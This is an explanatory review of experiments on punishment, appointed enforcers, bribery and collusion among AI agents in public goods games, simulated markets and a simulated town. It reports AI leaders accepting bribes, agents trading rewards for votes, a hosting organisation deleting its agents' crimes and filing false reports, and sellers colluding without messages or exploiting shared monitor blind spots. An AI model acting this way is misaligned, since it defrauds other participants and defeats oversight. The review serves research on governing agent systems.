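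The prompt may explain part of the result. It opened by telling the agents that they were in a public goods game, a name that a model will probably recognise from its training data, as *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out. A model that recognises the game may repeat the textbook answer, which is to give nothing. The prompt also asked the agents to reason deeply about the best strategy. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described the game as a community project instead, o1-mini's share of low contributions fell from 69% to 46%, but it still chose the sanctioning group only 29% of the time. It also kept free riding in tests with other payoffs. The community project test and the tests with other payoffs were each run only once.

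Other evidence supports a general effect of reasoning, at least in models of that period. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared models with and without reasoning in three cooperation games and three punishment games. The reasoning models cooperated less and punished less.

Newer reasoning models' behavior seems to depend more on how others treat them. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in October 2026. The models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with partners that tried to exploit them. Such models might respond well to peer punishment, but the experiment didn't include any.

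### Punishment that lowers contributions

In June 2026 Teo tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model in the game that Herrmann and colleagues used. Each token spent on punishment removed three from the target. The last column of the table shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it had contributed, so a positive number means the agents punished generosity.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last-round contribution, no punishment | Last-round contribution, punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
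|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Punishment didn't raise contributions at any model size. Three of the models mostly punished high contributors, and only the largest clearly targeted low contributors. How much punishment an agent received had almost no relation to how much it gave out in the next round, so the agents were not taking revenge. Calling the sanction a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

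Teo warns that the pattern of targets was unstable, and that the software treated answers it couldn't read as decisions not to punish. A bigger problem may be that the agents didn't know about punishment when they decided how much to contribute, since none of the contribution prompts that Teo prints mentions it. If they saw nothing else, the threat of punishment couldn't have influenced them. An agent that lost tokens may have seen only that its earnings were low, which would be a reason to contribute less.

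Punishment also had no decline in contributions to prevent, because Qwen's contributions stayed flat or rose without it. Among people, contributions fall over time without punishment. Contributors often give up when they see others free riding, and punishment works partly by keeping them from giving up.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found a similar failure in August across a wider range of models. Agents bought punishment in nearly all runs, and contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on it. Contributions didn't change in the two models that never punished, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Falling contributions may have caused some of the punishment, but the punishment did not stop the fall.

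There is at least one counterexample, a run that *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes in detail. Without punishment, contributions fell from 46% of the agents' tokens to zero over five rounds, while with punishment they rose from 49% to 56% and stayed there. The agents needed no punishment after the start. Human groups show the same pattern, in which a few early sanctions make the threat believable. The paper presents the run as an example of success, so it shows that language models can respond this way but not how often they do.

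### Testing the moralists

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested Boyd and Richerson's strategies in April 2025. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate out in two groups of four and split each bill equally. Ordering the cheap meal counted as cooperation and ordering the expensive one as free riding. Each agent's prompt assigned it one of four strategies:

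- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, then cooperates.
- An easy-going cooperator always cooperates and never punishes.
- A cooperator-punisher cooperates and punishes free riders.
- A moralist also punishes those who fail to punish.

After each meal, every agent compared its score with that of a randomly chosen agent and might switch to that agent's strategy. The chance of switching was 50% if the scores were equal and 88% if the other agent was 2 points ahead.

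The researchers ran six simulations of ten meals each. In the two where the model decided how much punishment cost, reluctant cooperators took over. In the other four, each punishment cost the target three or six times as much as the punisher, and the reluctant cooperators disappeared. Two of these four populations ended up entirely moralist, and the other two ended up as a mix of moralists and cooperator-punishers.

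This result agrees with Boyd and Richerson's model but is weak evidence about what language models would do on their own. The prompts told the agents when to punish, and the formula decided which strategies spread. The agents followed their assigned strategies perfectly, so the experiment mainly tested whether Llama could play the roles. No strategy involved continuing to free ride after being punished, and only one of the eight agents started as an easy-going cooperator, so second-order free riding had little chance to spread.

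*In Search of Machine Normativity* discusses a 2024 experiment that left more to the agents. They could develop metanorms like Axelrod's, punishing those who failed to punish cheating, but a willingness to punish helped only when the agents also agreed on what deserved punishment. When prompts made the agents very bold and vengeful, agents in two of ten runs cheated almost universally and punished anyone who punished cheating. The experimenters think the agents saw such punishment as disruptive.

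### What these agents lack

In Fehr and Gächter's explanation, cooperation depends on a mixture of people. Some are selfish, some cooperate if others do, and some will pay to punish. The punishers discipline the selfish players, which gives the rest a reason to keep cooperating. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and Teo both filled each group with copies of a single model, so if that model doesn't punish free riders, nobody in the group will. A better test would put two reliable punishers among five copies of o1-mini and see whether the copies started to contribute.

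Agents also lack a dependable motive to punish free riders. People do it out of anger, even when it costs them money. An operator could instruct its agent to punish, but it would pay for a benefit that goes mostly to other operators. Each operator would prefer that someone else's agent did the punishing, so the second-order problem returns among the operators.

The third missing condition is that agents respond reliably to punishment. Fehr and Gächter's players usually understood why they had lost tokens and gave more in the next round. But Anchor, the main offender in the simulated town, took the sanctions against it as more of the conflict its instructions called for. This condition may be the easiest to supply, because a system can make sure the agent sees a clear reason for each penalty before its next decision.

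It is unclear how far these failures extend to other models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models across 38 games, and Teo notes that their cooperation rates differed by a factor of up to 48. The free riding of o1-mini and the misdirected punishment of the mid-sized Qwen models could easily be specific to those models, which are now old. The preference for rewards is more likely to be general, since all nine versions that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested had it.

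Agents that write their own rules don't seem to choose peer punishment either. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed rules for their society in 30 separate runs, and no run produced a rule under which members would pay to punish one another. An evolutionary search for good rules did find such a rule. The agents proposed many penalties, but always ones that the simulation or an overseer would impose. That may have been sensible, because honest agents in Ng and Shen's market earned less when agents paid to punish others than under any of the other seven arrangements.

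## Appointed enforcers, and keeping them honest

A group can appoint an enforcer, an agent or body with the power to sanction on everyone's behalf, instead of waiting for volunteers. Members usually pay into a common fund for the enforcer before anyone knows whether there will be an offence, as taxpayers pay for a police force. Researchers call this pool punishment.

The fund costs money even when everybody behaves, but it exposes second-order free riders. Without it, they can spread unnoticed, because as long as all members contribute to the common pot, one that would pay to punish a free rider looks the same as one that wouldn't. With the fund, the enforcer can immediately see which members haven't paid and fine them.

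### Fining those who don't pay in

Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, modelled how the two kinds of punishment compete. In their main example, groups of five form at random from a population of 100. Each player can give 1 unit, which is tripled and goes to the other players, give nothing, or stay out and earn 1 for certain. A peer punisher also pays 0.7 for each free rider it punishes, and the free rider loses 0.7. A pool punisher instead pays 0.7 into the fund beforehand, and each payment adds 0.7 to the fine on every offender. Players copy those who earn more and occasionally try a strategy at random. The table gives the long-run result when copying is strong and random experiments are rare.

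| Sanctions available | Fund fines free riders only | Fund also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Fund only | One player in seven pays in | Everyone pays in |
| Fund and peer punishment | About 95% are peer punishers | Everyone pays in |

If the fund fines only free riders, members that contribute to the group effort but don't pay into the fund earn more than those that do both, and the fund runs out of money. Fining members that don't pay in as well makes the fund very stable, but pool punishers then earn less than peer punishers when no one needs punishing (1.3 each, compared with 2).

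In this model, neither system gets started unless players can stay out. If everyone has to take part, free riders take over permanently. If players can stay out, a population of free riders earns nothing, so its members leave for a guaranteed payoff of 1, and the few who later return may do so as contributors.

*The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) tested the prediction on 238 first-year students in Vienna, in 18 groups that each played 50 rounds. Before every round, each student chose to play without punishment, with peer punishment or with a fund, or to sit the round out. Most began with peer punishment. The fund took over in six of the nine groups where it fined students who didn't pay into it as well as free riders, and in none of the nine where it fined only free riders. Students also contributed far more often where non-payers faced a fine. They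 accepted a lower reward in return, since full cooperation earned 1.5 per round under the fund and 2 under peer punishment.

A market for AI agents could meet the condition fairly easily by requiring each agent to pay an entry fee before it can trade. Who decides to set up the fund also matters. *Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* finds that such institutions are at risk if the group that decides on them differs from the group that benefits. If three markets depend on one fishery and only one of them votes on enforcement, its members would pay the full cost but get only a third of the benefit.

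### When an enforcer does better than the community

The community can also deter offenders by refusing to cooperate with them, without paying anyone. *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020) works out when using an enforcer is better. In its model, producers choose how much effort to put into cooperation, which benefits everyone else, and an enforcer can spend effort to hurt a producer that shirks. The enforcer needs an incentive to do this. If it lets an offence pass, the producers stop cooperating for good, and it loses everything it would have gained from them.

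Suppose ten producers each give every other member, including the enforcer, 1 unit per round by cooperating. With a discount factor of 0.9, their future cooperation is worth 10 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 90 to the enforcer, so it will give up as much as 90 to punish one offence. If each unit it gives up takes 2 from the offender, it can threaten a loss of up to 180.

In this example, adding community punishment would weaken the total threat. If the other nine producers also stopped cooperating for five rounds, the offender would lose about 33, but so would the enforcer, whose future would then be worth only 57. That would reduce the enforcer's punishment by 66, so the total threat would fall from 180 to 147.

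The result reverses if the enforcer is ineffective. If each unit it spends takes only half a unit from the offender, adding the community's punishment raises the threat from 45 to about 62. The reversal happens at the point where each unit spent takes exactly one unit from the offender. If the enforcer is effective enough, the best arrangement is a single harsh punishment followed by an immediate return to normal.

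Appointing an enforcer also means losing a producer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that this is worthwhile if the group is large enough, its members are patient enough or the enforcer is effective enough. A small, impatient group with a weak enforcer does better if everyone produces. Enforcers also make accidents less dangerous. When the community punishes defectors itself, one mistaken defection can set off a general collapse. With an enforcer, collapse requires a mistake by a producer and then another by the enforcer. If each mistake has a 1% chance, the chance of both is one in 10,000.

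This leaves the question of who guards the guardians, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz took as the title of a Nobel lecture in 2007. Sigmund and colleagues leave the question open. Acemoglu and Wolitzky answer that the community does, by threatening to stop cooperating. That threat restrains an AI enforcer only if the enforcer gains from the group's cooperation, cares about later rounds and expects the others to react. An enforcer that receives a flat fee and shuts down after one case meets none of these conditions. Even if an enforcer has a stake in the group, somebody may offer it more than that stake is worth.

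### What bribery did to human groups

*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes a 2017 experiment in which enforcers could receive such an offer. Muthukrishna and three colleagues had 274 people in Canada play a public goods game in groups of four to seven. Each round, a different player acted as leader and could use tax money to punish the others. In some games, players could also pay the leader. For each player, the leader had to choose between punishing, accepting the payment and doing nothing, so a player whose payment was accepted avoided punishment.

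When bribery was possible, contributions fell by 25%. In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, the leader is tempted to take bribes because they can bring in more than a share of the pot. If the other three players each put 10 tokens into the pot, the leader gets 12 tokens back, but if they give those tokens to the leader instead, the leader gets 30.

Strong leaders, whose punishments took more from the target, had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe as weak leaders. Without bribery, strong leaders raised contributions when the shared pot paid a low return, but with bribery they lowered them. Leaders who had grown up in more corrupt countries were also somewhat more willing to accept bribes.

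The researchers then tried two kinds of disclosure. One showed everyone what the leader had contributed. The other also showed each player's contribution and bribe, without names, and what the leader did in response. The table compares contributions with those in the same game without bribery. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely contributions vary, and 0.1 is about a third of a point out of 10.

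| Leader and pot | Bribery, nothing disclosed | Leader's contribution disclosed | Everything disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak leader, low multiplier | −0.21 | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Strong leader, low multiplier | −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.06 |
| Weak leader, high multiplier | −0.39 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Strong leader, high multiplier | −0.57 | −0.44 | −0.25 |

Full disclosure undid most of the damage under strong leaders. With weak leaders and a low multiplier, full disclosure had no effect, and disclosing only the leader's contribution made things worse. Muthukrishna's explanation is that people learn from disclosure what others actually do. If most leaders give little and can't punish much, players learn that giving little is normal. Where bribery is already common, they also learn how much to pay.

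Forcing leaders to put all their own money into the pot, so that they depended on its success, also failed when leaders were weak and the multiplier was low. Muthukrishna considers that result ambiguous.

### AI leaders with the power to fine

Razan Baltaji and Lav Varshney adapted this game for AI agents in *When Transparency Backfires*. They ran 4,320 games of 15 rounds, each played by five copies of either GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5. Every agent received 10 points a round, and the same agent led throughout. The leader could fine the others up to a fixed total without losing any points, and no one received the fined points. Unlike the human leaders, it could take a payment and still fine the agent that had paid.

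All agents were told to maximise their own earnings. Some leaders were also told to maximise the group's earnings, and some of these were told to put the group first if the two goals conflicted. In a third of the games, one member was a simple program that never contributed and offered the leader 1 point every round. The table shows the group's average earnings per round. A group that contributed nothing and paid no fines would earn 50, and one that contributed everything would earn 125 on average.

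| Model and leader's goal | Fines only | Payments allowed | Paying free rider added | Same, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, own earnings | 92.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT, own and group | 84.8 | 79.7 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT, group first | 97.2 | 91.8 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Claude, own earnings | 83.3 | 73.7 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Claude, own and group | 75.1 | 72.4 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| Claude, group first | 65.6 | 63.2 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

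Allowing payments lowered earnings in every row. The drop was significant for all three kinds of GPT leader and for Claude leaders whose only goal was their own earnings.

GPT leaders were more lenient with agents that offered a bribe. Leaders with no group goal fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if the free riders offered nothing and 1.8 points if they offered a bribe. An agent gained 3, 5 or 7 points by keeping all 10 of its points instead of contributing them, depending on the pot's rate of return. The 7.7-point fine was larger than any of these gains, but a 1-point bribe plus a 1.8-point fine came to 2.8 points, which is less than any of them. Members chose whether to offer a bribe, so the comparison is not randomised, but the gap is very large.

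Telling leaders to put the group first didn't remove the bias. These leaders fined free riders 2.3 points if they had offered nothing and 0.7 points if they had offered something. Even the higher fine is too small to deter free riding. Fines destroy points, so a leader told to raise the group's total has a reason to keep them low, although larger fines might raise the total later.

Refusing a payment worked better. After a GPT leader refused one, the member who had offered it gave 1.2 to 2.9 points more in the next round, depending on the leader's goal. When a free rider paid and escaped punishment, it kept paying and free riding in at least three-quarters of cases.

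Claude agents hardly ever offered to pay, and most Claude leaders gave heavier fines to the few that did. But when payments were possible, Claude leaders that had only their own earnings to think about raised their fines by 26%, while contributions in their groups fell by 16%. Baltaji and Varshney call this a failure of calibration, since the fines destroyed points without keeping contributions up. It isn't clear why the possibility of a payment made leaders harsher. An instruction to put the group first gave GPT its highest earnings and Claude its lowest, with Claude members contributing only about 2 of their 10 points.

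Disclosure let every agent see all earlier contributions, offers to the leader, and the leader's responses and fines. In groups with the paying free rider, it lowered earnings significantly in five of the six rows. Under GPT leaders with no group goal, the other members' contributions fell from 6.3 points to 3.2, and their offers to the leader rose ninefold from a very low level. These members could see that bribery worked, but Claude groups also earned less with disclosure even though their members still rarely paid the leader, so watching one agent free ride may be enough to discourage others. The agents saw the free rider's behaviour and the leader's together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

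Without the programmed free rider, disclosure lowered earnings by 7% for GPT leaders with no group goal and raised them by 9% for Claude leaders that put the group first. It made no clear difference in the other four cases.

The human experiment suggests that disclosure helps when the leader is strong or the shared pot has a high return. Baltaji and Varshney varied both factors but report only averages across them, so it is still unclear whether the same is true of AI agents. Their agents also could not replace a leader, no matter how much they knew about it.

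### Managers, salaries and elections

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, did let agents vote for a manager. Groups of five played the usual public goods game with 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6. The manager saw every contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from another agent, and each token spent on reward gave an agent 3. Games lasted 20 rounds, with an election every five rounds in most set-ups. The six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, are all old by now.

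The largest rise was among Grok agents, where the share that contributed anything went from 16% without a manager to 100% with one. But the groups with managers could also exchange messages, and messages alone brought the share to 95%. Qwen's share rose from zero to 62% with messages alone, and to between 56% and 76% with messages and a manager.

Mixed groups give a fairer test of managers, because their members could exchange messages whether or not they had one. Each group contained five of the six models. With an elected manager, at least 99% of agents contributed something in every mix. Without one, the share was 99.5% in the mix that left out Qwen, but only 80% to 90% in the five that included it. A manager therefore seems to matter when some members are inclined to free ride.

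In another test, each group had four agents built on one model and a manager built on another. The managers never spent any tokens on punishment or reward, yet at least 91% of agents contributed. The manager's messages, or just its presence, may have been enough to get agents to contribute.

When the manager was paid, most models' agents privately offered more rewards for votes. With a salary of 5 tokens a round, offers per 100 turns rose from 12 to 26 among Qwen agents and from 20 to 24 among Claude agents. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents, which had made no offers without the salary, made a few. GPT-4o agents made none either way. Both sides kept their word in only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace.

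Some of this may be ordinary campaigning. In one message that counted as a deal, a Claude agent asked for a vote and promised to reward members who cooperated. Groups with Claude managers also earned the most. Seyedin and colleagues admit that such deals are hard to distinguish from good leadership.

Hiding the manager's punishments made some of the other agents slightly less honest. When everyone could see who had lost tokens and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok agents always contributed roughly what they had promised. When the target learned only that it had lost tokens, these agents broke 2% to 4% of their promises. Qwen agents broke about 21% in both cases. The experiment measured lies by the members, so it doesn't show whether managers abused their power when their punishments were hidden.

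Elections almost never replaced the manager. Groups of a single model re-elected the manager in all 27 elections, and mixed groups chose a new one in only four of 48. Agents who wanted a change split their votes among several challengers, so an incumbent with two votes could beat three rivals with one each. In those four elections, Claude and Grok agents took the job from each other.

Elections might still be able to remove a bad manager. The mixed groups had little reason to want a new one, because nearly everyone was contributing. A proper test would need a manager that took bribes or punished contributors.

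These samples are all small, as most set-ups ran five times and some only twice. Seyedin and colleagues also report averages without any measure of spread. They ran the arrangement without managers or messages twice for each model, and the share of Gemini agents that contributed was 96% in one set of runs and 55.5% in the other. Small differences between set-ups therefore mean very little.

### A dishonest host

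A company competing in an agent market might own the enforcer outright, rather than influence it through bribes or votes. The fourth study in *Guardrails Between Agents* tested this case, after three studies in which an honest program ran the simulated town. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations. Organisation C had four of them, including Anchor, the main offender in the earlier studies. All four crime tools were supposed to be blocked, and any crime that got past the block could lead to a sanction.

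In 10 of the 20 runs, C hosted the town. It operated the block, kept the only log and judged every report. In the other 10, each organisation kept its own copy of a signed record. An action took effect only if both of the other organisations accepted it, and a report succeeded only if the two organisations besides the accused's both found the crime in their records.

C cheated in half of each set. A script let C's agents use the crime tools, deleted their crimes from C's log, and accused an innocent agent from another organisation every four game hours.

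| Who enforces | C's conduct | Crimes | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | Honest | 0 | – |
| C alone | Cheats | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Every organisation | Honest | 0 | – |
| Every organisation | Cheats | 0 | 0 of 55 |

An honest host did as well as the shared record. The dishonest host upheld none of the 42 genuine complaints against its agents. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, more than half of them against agents of its own organisation, C, so the cheating hurt C's agents too.

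Hyland-Wood and colleagues say that most of this follows from the design. C's false claims couldn't succeed under the shared record because the rules never relied on C's word about its own agents or accusations. The agents' reactions were less predictable. The researchers expected the victims to give up on reporting or to retaliate, but agents of the two honest organisations filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, even though none had succeeded. They didn't retaliate, and nobody proposed removing any of C's agents.

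This is a problem for Acemoglu and Wolitzky's explanation of what keeps enforcers honest. Their enforcer stays honest because the community would stop cooperating if it didn't, but these agents carried on as before after the host cheated them. All of them ran on one Grok model, and two game days may be too short for a revolt. Still, it is risky to rely on agents to discipline a host that cheats them.

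### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to block payments to the enforcer. In Baltaji and Varshney's games, GPT groups earned 6% to 9% more when payments were impossible. As with other blocks, another agent's operator could get around it, for example by giving the enforcer's operator a contract.

Rotation makes a bribe less valuable, because the next enforcer may not honour the deal. But an enforcer who will soon be replaced also has less to lose by being dishonest. In the human bribery game, the leader changed every round, and bribery still reduced contributions by a quarter. Nobody ran the same game with a permanent leader, so rotation may have reduced the harm without preventing it. In Seyedin and colleagues' games, groups that changed managers every round earned only about 1% less on average than groups with a permanent one. The effect of rotation on corruption among AI agents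 is unknown. Drawing the enforcer at random after an offence might work better, since an offender wouldn't know in advance whom to bribe.

The evidence for elections is weak. *When Transparency Backfires* cites a 2026 study by Faulkner and colleagues in which elected leaders improved the welfare of groups of AI agents, but Seyedin and colleagues found almost no turnover. Voting on whether to keep the incumbent before anyone names a challenger would at least stop the opposition from splitting its vote. This would help only if agents recognised bad enforcement and voted against it, but the victims in the simulated town never tried to remove anyone.

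Using several independent checkers has the best support, though mainly from logic. How well it works depends on how many must agree. Suppose each of five checkers independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and corrupt checkers always vote for the wrong result.

| Votes needed to convict | Chance of convicting an innocent agent | Chance of letting off a guilty one |
|---|---|---|
| The only checker's | 10% | 10% |
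| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring everyone to agree protects innocent agents, but it also means that one ally can keep a guilty agent from being punished. The shared record in the simulated town had this weakness, because a report failed unless both outside organisations confirmed it. One organisation could also have refused every action by a rival. The script included neither tactic. A majority rule is safer where there are enough organisations to form a majority.

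The figures also depend on the checkers being independent, and five copies of one model are not. The checkers in the town only had to look for an entry in a record, but even honest checkers will disagree on cases that require judgement. Sharing the record gives every organisation a copy of whatever the others put in it, including private data.

None of these experiments tested an appeal to humans. People could have handled the caseload, since the dishonest host's five runs produced only 97 reports and complaints in total. The victims also kept complaining when it did no good, which suggests that they would have used an appeal. But a human judge with access only to C's log would have found no trace of the 71 crimes. An appeal therefore needs a record that the enforcer can't edit and a judge the enforcer doesn't pay. If the judge also fails, operators can move their agents to another market,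 provided one exists.

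## Collusion against the rules

Most of the enforcement described so far assumes that agents have reasons to act against one another. For example, a cheated buyer complains about the seller, and an organisation refuses to confirm a competitor's false record. If agents cooperate to break the rules, this source of evidence disappears, and even an honest judge with a secure record may have no case to hear. When two sellers keep prices high together, neither has a reason to complain, and their customers may never learn that a lower price was possible.

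Collusion, or unwanted cooperation, doesn't include weaker agents that band together to restrain a dangerous one. It can arise in three places:

- among the watched, as when sellers fix prices
- between watcher and watched, as when a reviewer passes bad work, whether for a bribe or because it favours the agent it is reviewing
- among watchers, as when two organisations that check each other's agents agree to overlook breaches

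### The same choice without an agreement

Copies of one model that face the same situation tend to make the same choice, so they can act together without an agreement. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) tested this in a minority game, where players choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. Of the 11 agents, some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small, uncertain advantage, which disappeared when there were two or three. Six Pro agents did worse than the five weaker ones. If six of the 11 players pick the same side, they are the majority and lose.

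This was a small pilot with one pair of models. In the minority game, choosing alike hurt the Pro agents, but it could benefit sellers. If every copy of a model works out that a price cut would start a price war, they all keep prices high without sending any messages that a monitor could find.

Similarity among monitors is also a problem. Suppose five monitors each miss 20% of breaches. All five will miss the same breach 0.032% of the time (0.2⁵) if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if the monitors are identical. In the middle row of the table, all the monitors are unable to recognise the same 10% of breaches, and each independently misses a ninth of the rest.

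| Errors of the five monitors | Chance that all five miss a breach |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.032% |
| Half from a shared blind spot | 10% |
| Identical | 20% |

If the monitors share a blind spot, adding more of them never reduces the chance that they all miss a breach below 10%. This matters little for deterring small breaches made at random. Even if the monitors are identical, the penalty needed to deter an agent from a breach that gains it 10 rises only from about 10 to 12.5. But an agent that learns which kind of breach all the monitors overlook can repeat it without risk.

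Real models are somewhere between independent and identical. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The 60% figure measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Still, the results suggest that more accurate monitors may be less independent.

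Using models from different suppliers helps, but less than one might hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) notes that even varied judges fail together if they all rely on the same faulty evidence.

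Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record each verdict before the reviewers see one another's. The planted breaches used to test one reviewer can also show how far several monitors' blind spots overlap. If five monitors each missed 20% of breaches independently, there would probably be no breach among 1,000 that all five missed, so 50 such breaches would clearly show a shared blind spot.

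### Two firms that divide a market

Pierucci and colleagues tested whether sanctions can break up collusion among monitored agents, using the system of warnings, fines and suspensions whose repair rules appeared earlier. Two AI firms chose how much of two products to make each round, and prices fell as total output rose, a setup economists call Cournot competition. The firms couldn't exchange messages but could see past output, prices and profits.

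The set-up follows an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues. In one version, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the cheaper product different for each firm. The price of a product was 100 minus half the total output. The standard theory then gives these results:

| What the firms do | Profit per firm, per round |
|---|---|
| Compete in both products | 1,444 each |
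| Each makes only its cheaper product | 1,800 each |
| One sticks to the division, the other breaks it | 1,200 and 2,000 |

Two firms can divide a market by product without either proposing it, because each can see that the other has left one product alone. The division raises prices from about 63 to 70. Customers lose 889 per round, while the two firms together gain 711. A firm that breaks the division gains 200 once, but loses 356 in every later round if the other firm returns to competing.

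Pierucci and colleagues compared no governance, a written ban on collusion in each firm's prompt, and public sanctions. Under public sanctions, a program that used no language model checked output for suspicious patterns. A firm that the program flagged received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Both firms received notices about enforcement every round.

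The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). The score depended on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, compared with ordinary competition. Each arrangement had 90 runs, divided among three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs.

| Measure | No governance | Written ban | Public sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
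| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini. Most models did obey a plain command in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing test. A missing certificate is easy to recognise, but an agent whose firm makes only its cheaper product may not classify that as collusion.

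In the numerical example, each firm gains 356 per round by dividing the market. The lowest fine would take 630 from a profit of 1,800, so it would deter firms if the chance of being fined were at least 56%. The second level of fine would need a chance of only 26%. The threat alone wasn't enough in the experiment, where the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine of the 90 runs had no sanction.

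The program looked for specialisation and dominance, the same features that determined the collusion score. Firms could therefore have learned to look competitive on those measures while keeping prices high. Total profits were 16% lower with sanctions than with no governance, but fines also reduce profits, so the difference doesn't show whether prices fell. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite this kind of gaming.

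Mixing models didn't prevent collusion. Without governance, mixed pairs averaged 3.22, compared with 2.98 for identical pairs. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which mixing models did reduce collusion, so whether it helps probably depends on the market.

### When confession pays

Competition authorities often break up cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses. As Idowu and colleagues recount, the European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 for fixing prices. Another member of the cartel, MAN, was spared its entire fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

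Suppose agents A and B each gain 10 by colluding. If both stay silent, investigators have a 10% chance of proving the case and fining each of them 40, so each ends up with 6 on average. The first to confess pays no fine and keeps its gain, while the other pays 40. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first. The table gives A's result, then B's.

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
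| A stays silent | 6, 6 | −30, 10 |
| A confesses | 10, −30 | −10, −10 |

Whatever B does, A does better by confessing. The same is true for B, so both can expect to lose 10, and they would do better not to collude.

Collusion is harder to break when it could continue. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of rounds worth 6 each is worth 60 today. If a confession ends the collusion, A should confess only if it estimates at least a 71% chance that B will confess. Leniency therefore works best when an investigation has already led each colluder to expect the other to confess.

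Several features of AI agents could remove the incentive to confess:

- If one company pays the fines for both agents, it adds up the two results in each cell. Joint silence is worth 12 and every other outcome −20, so the company wants both agents to stay silent.
- If A and B are copies with different owners, each may expect the other to choose as it does. They then compare joint silence, worth 6 each, with joint confession, worth −10.
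- If an agent gives no weight to fines, perhaps because its operator will soon delete it, every cell is worth 10 to it.

An agent also has to know that it is colluding before it can confess. Idowu and colleagues note that an agent may have learned a collusive strategy in training without representing it as collusion, so it would have nothing to report.

They describe a rule for pricing agents, proposed by Banerjee in 2023, that avoids this problem. The first seller to cut its price receives a revenue guarantee if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. Every seller then wants to move first, so prices should fall without the authority paying anything. No seller has to admit or even recognise that it was colluding.

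### Rewards, audits, rotation and market design

Authorities can also pay informers. Idowu and colleagues report that in the United States, paying informers a share of the fines seems to have substantially increased the number of good tips. Besides tempting agents to file false reports, a reward could lead colluders to take turns confessing. In the example above, suppose the first to confess also receives a reward R. If two agents collude and one confesses, together they make

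(10 + R) − 30 = R − 20.

A reward above 20 would therefore make it profitable to collude just to collect the reward. A company that owned both agents would prefer confession to silence only if the reward were above 32. No reward can therefore make such a company confess without also making this fraud profitable.

An informer with no stake in the market avoids some of these problems. Idowu and colleagues suggest using agents whose only task is to find collusion and rewarding them for reports that an overseer confirms. Such an agent doesn't gain customers when a seller is suspended, but the overseer still needs evidence it can check.

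Auditors can look for collusion even when no participant is willing to report it. Regulators of electricity markets already screen bids for signs of coordination. But among AI agents, similar prices may only show that the sellers use the same model. Auditors can also rerun a market of AI agents with their messages removed, which they can't do with people. If prices fall, the messages probably helped to keep them high. If prices stay high, the cause may be similar reasoning, and banning messages would not help.

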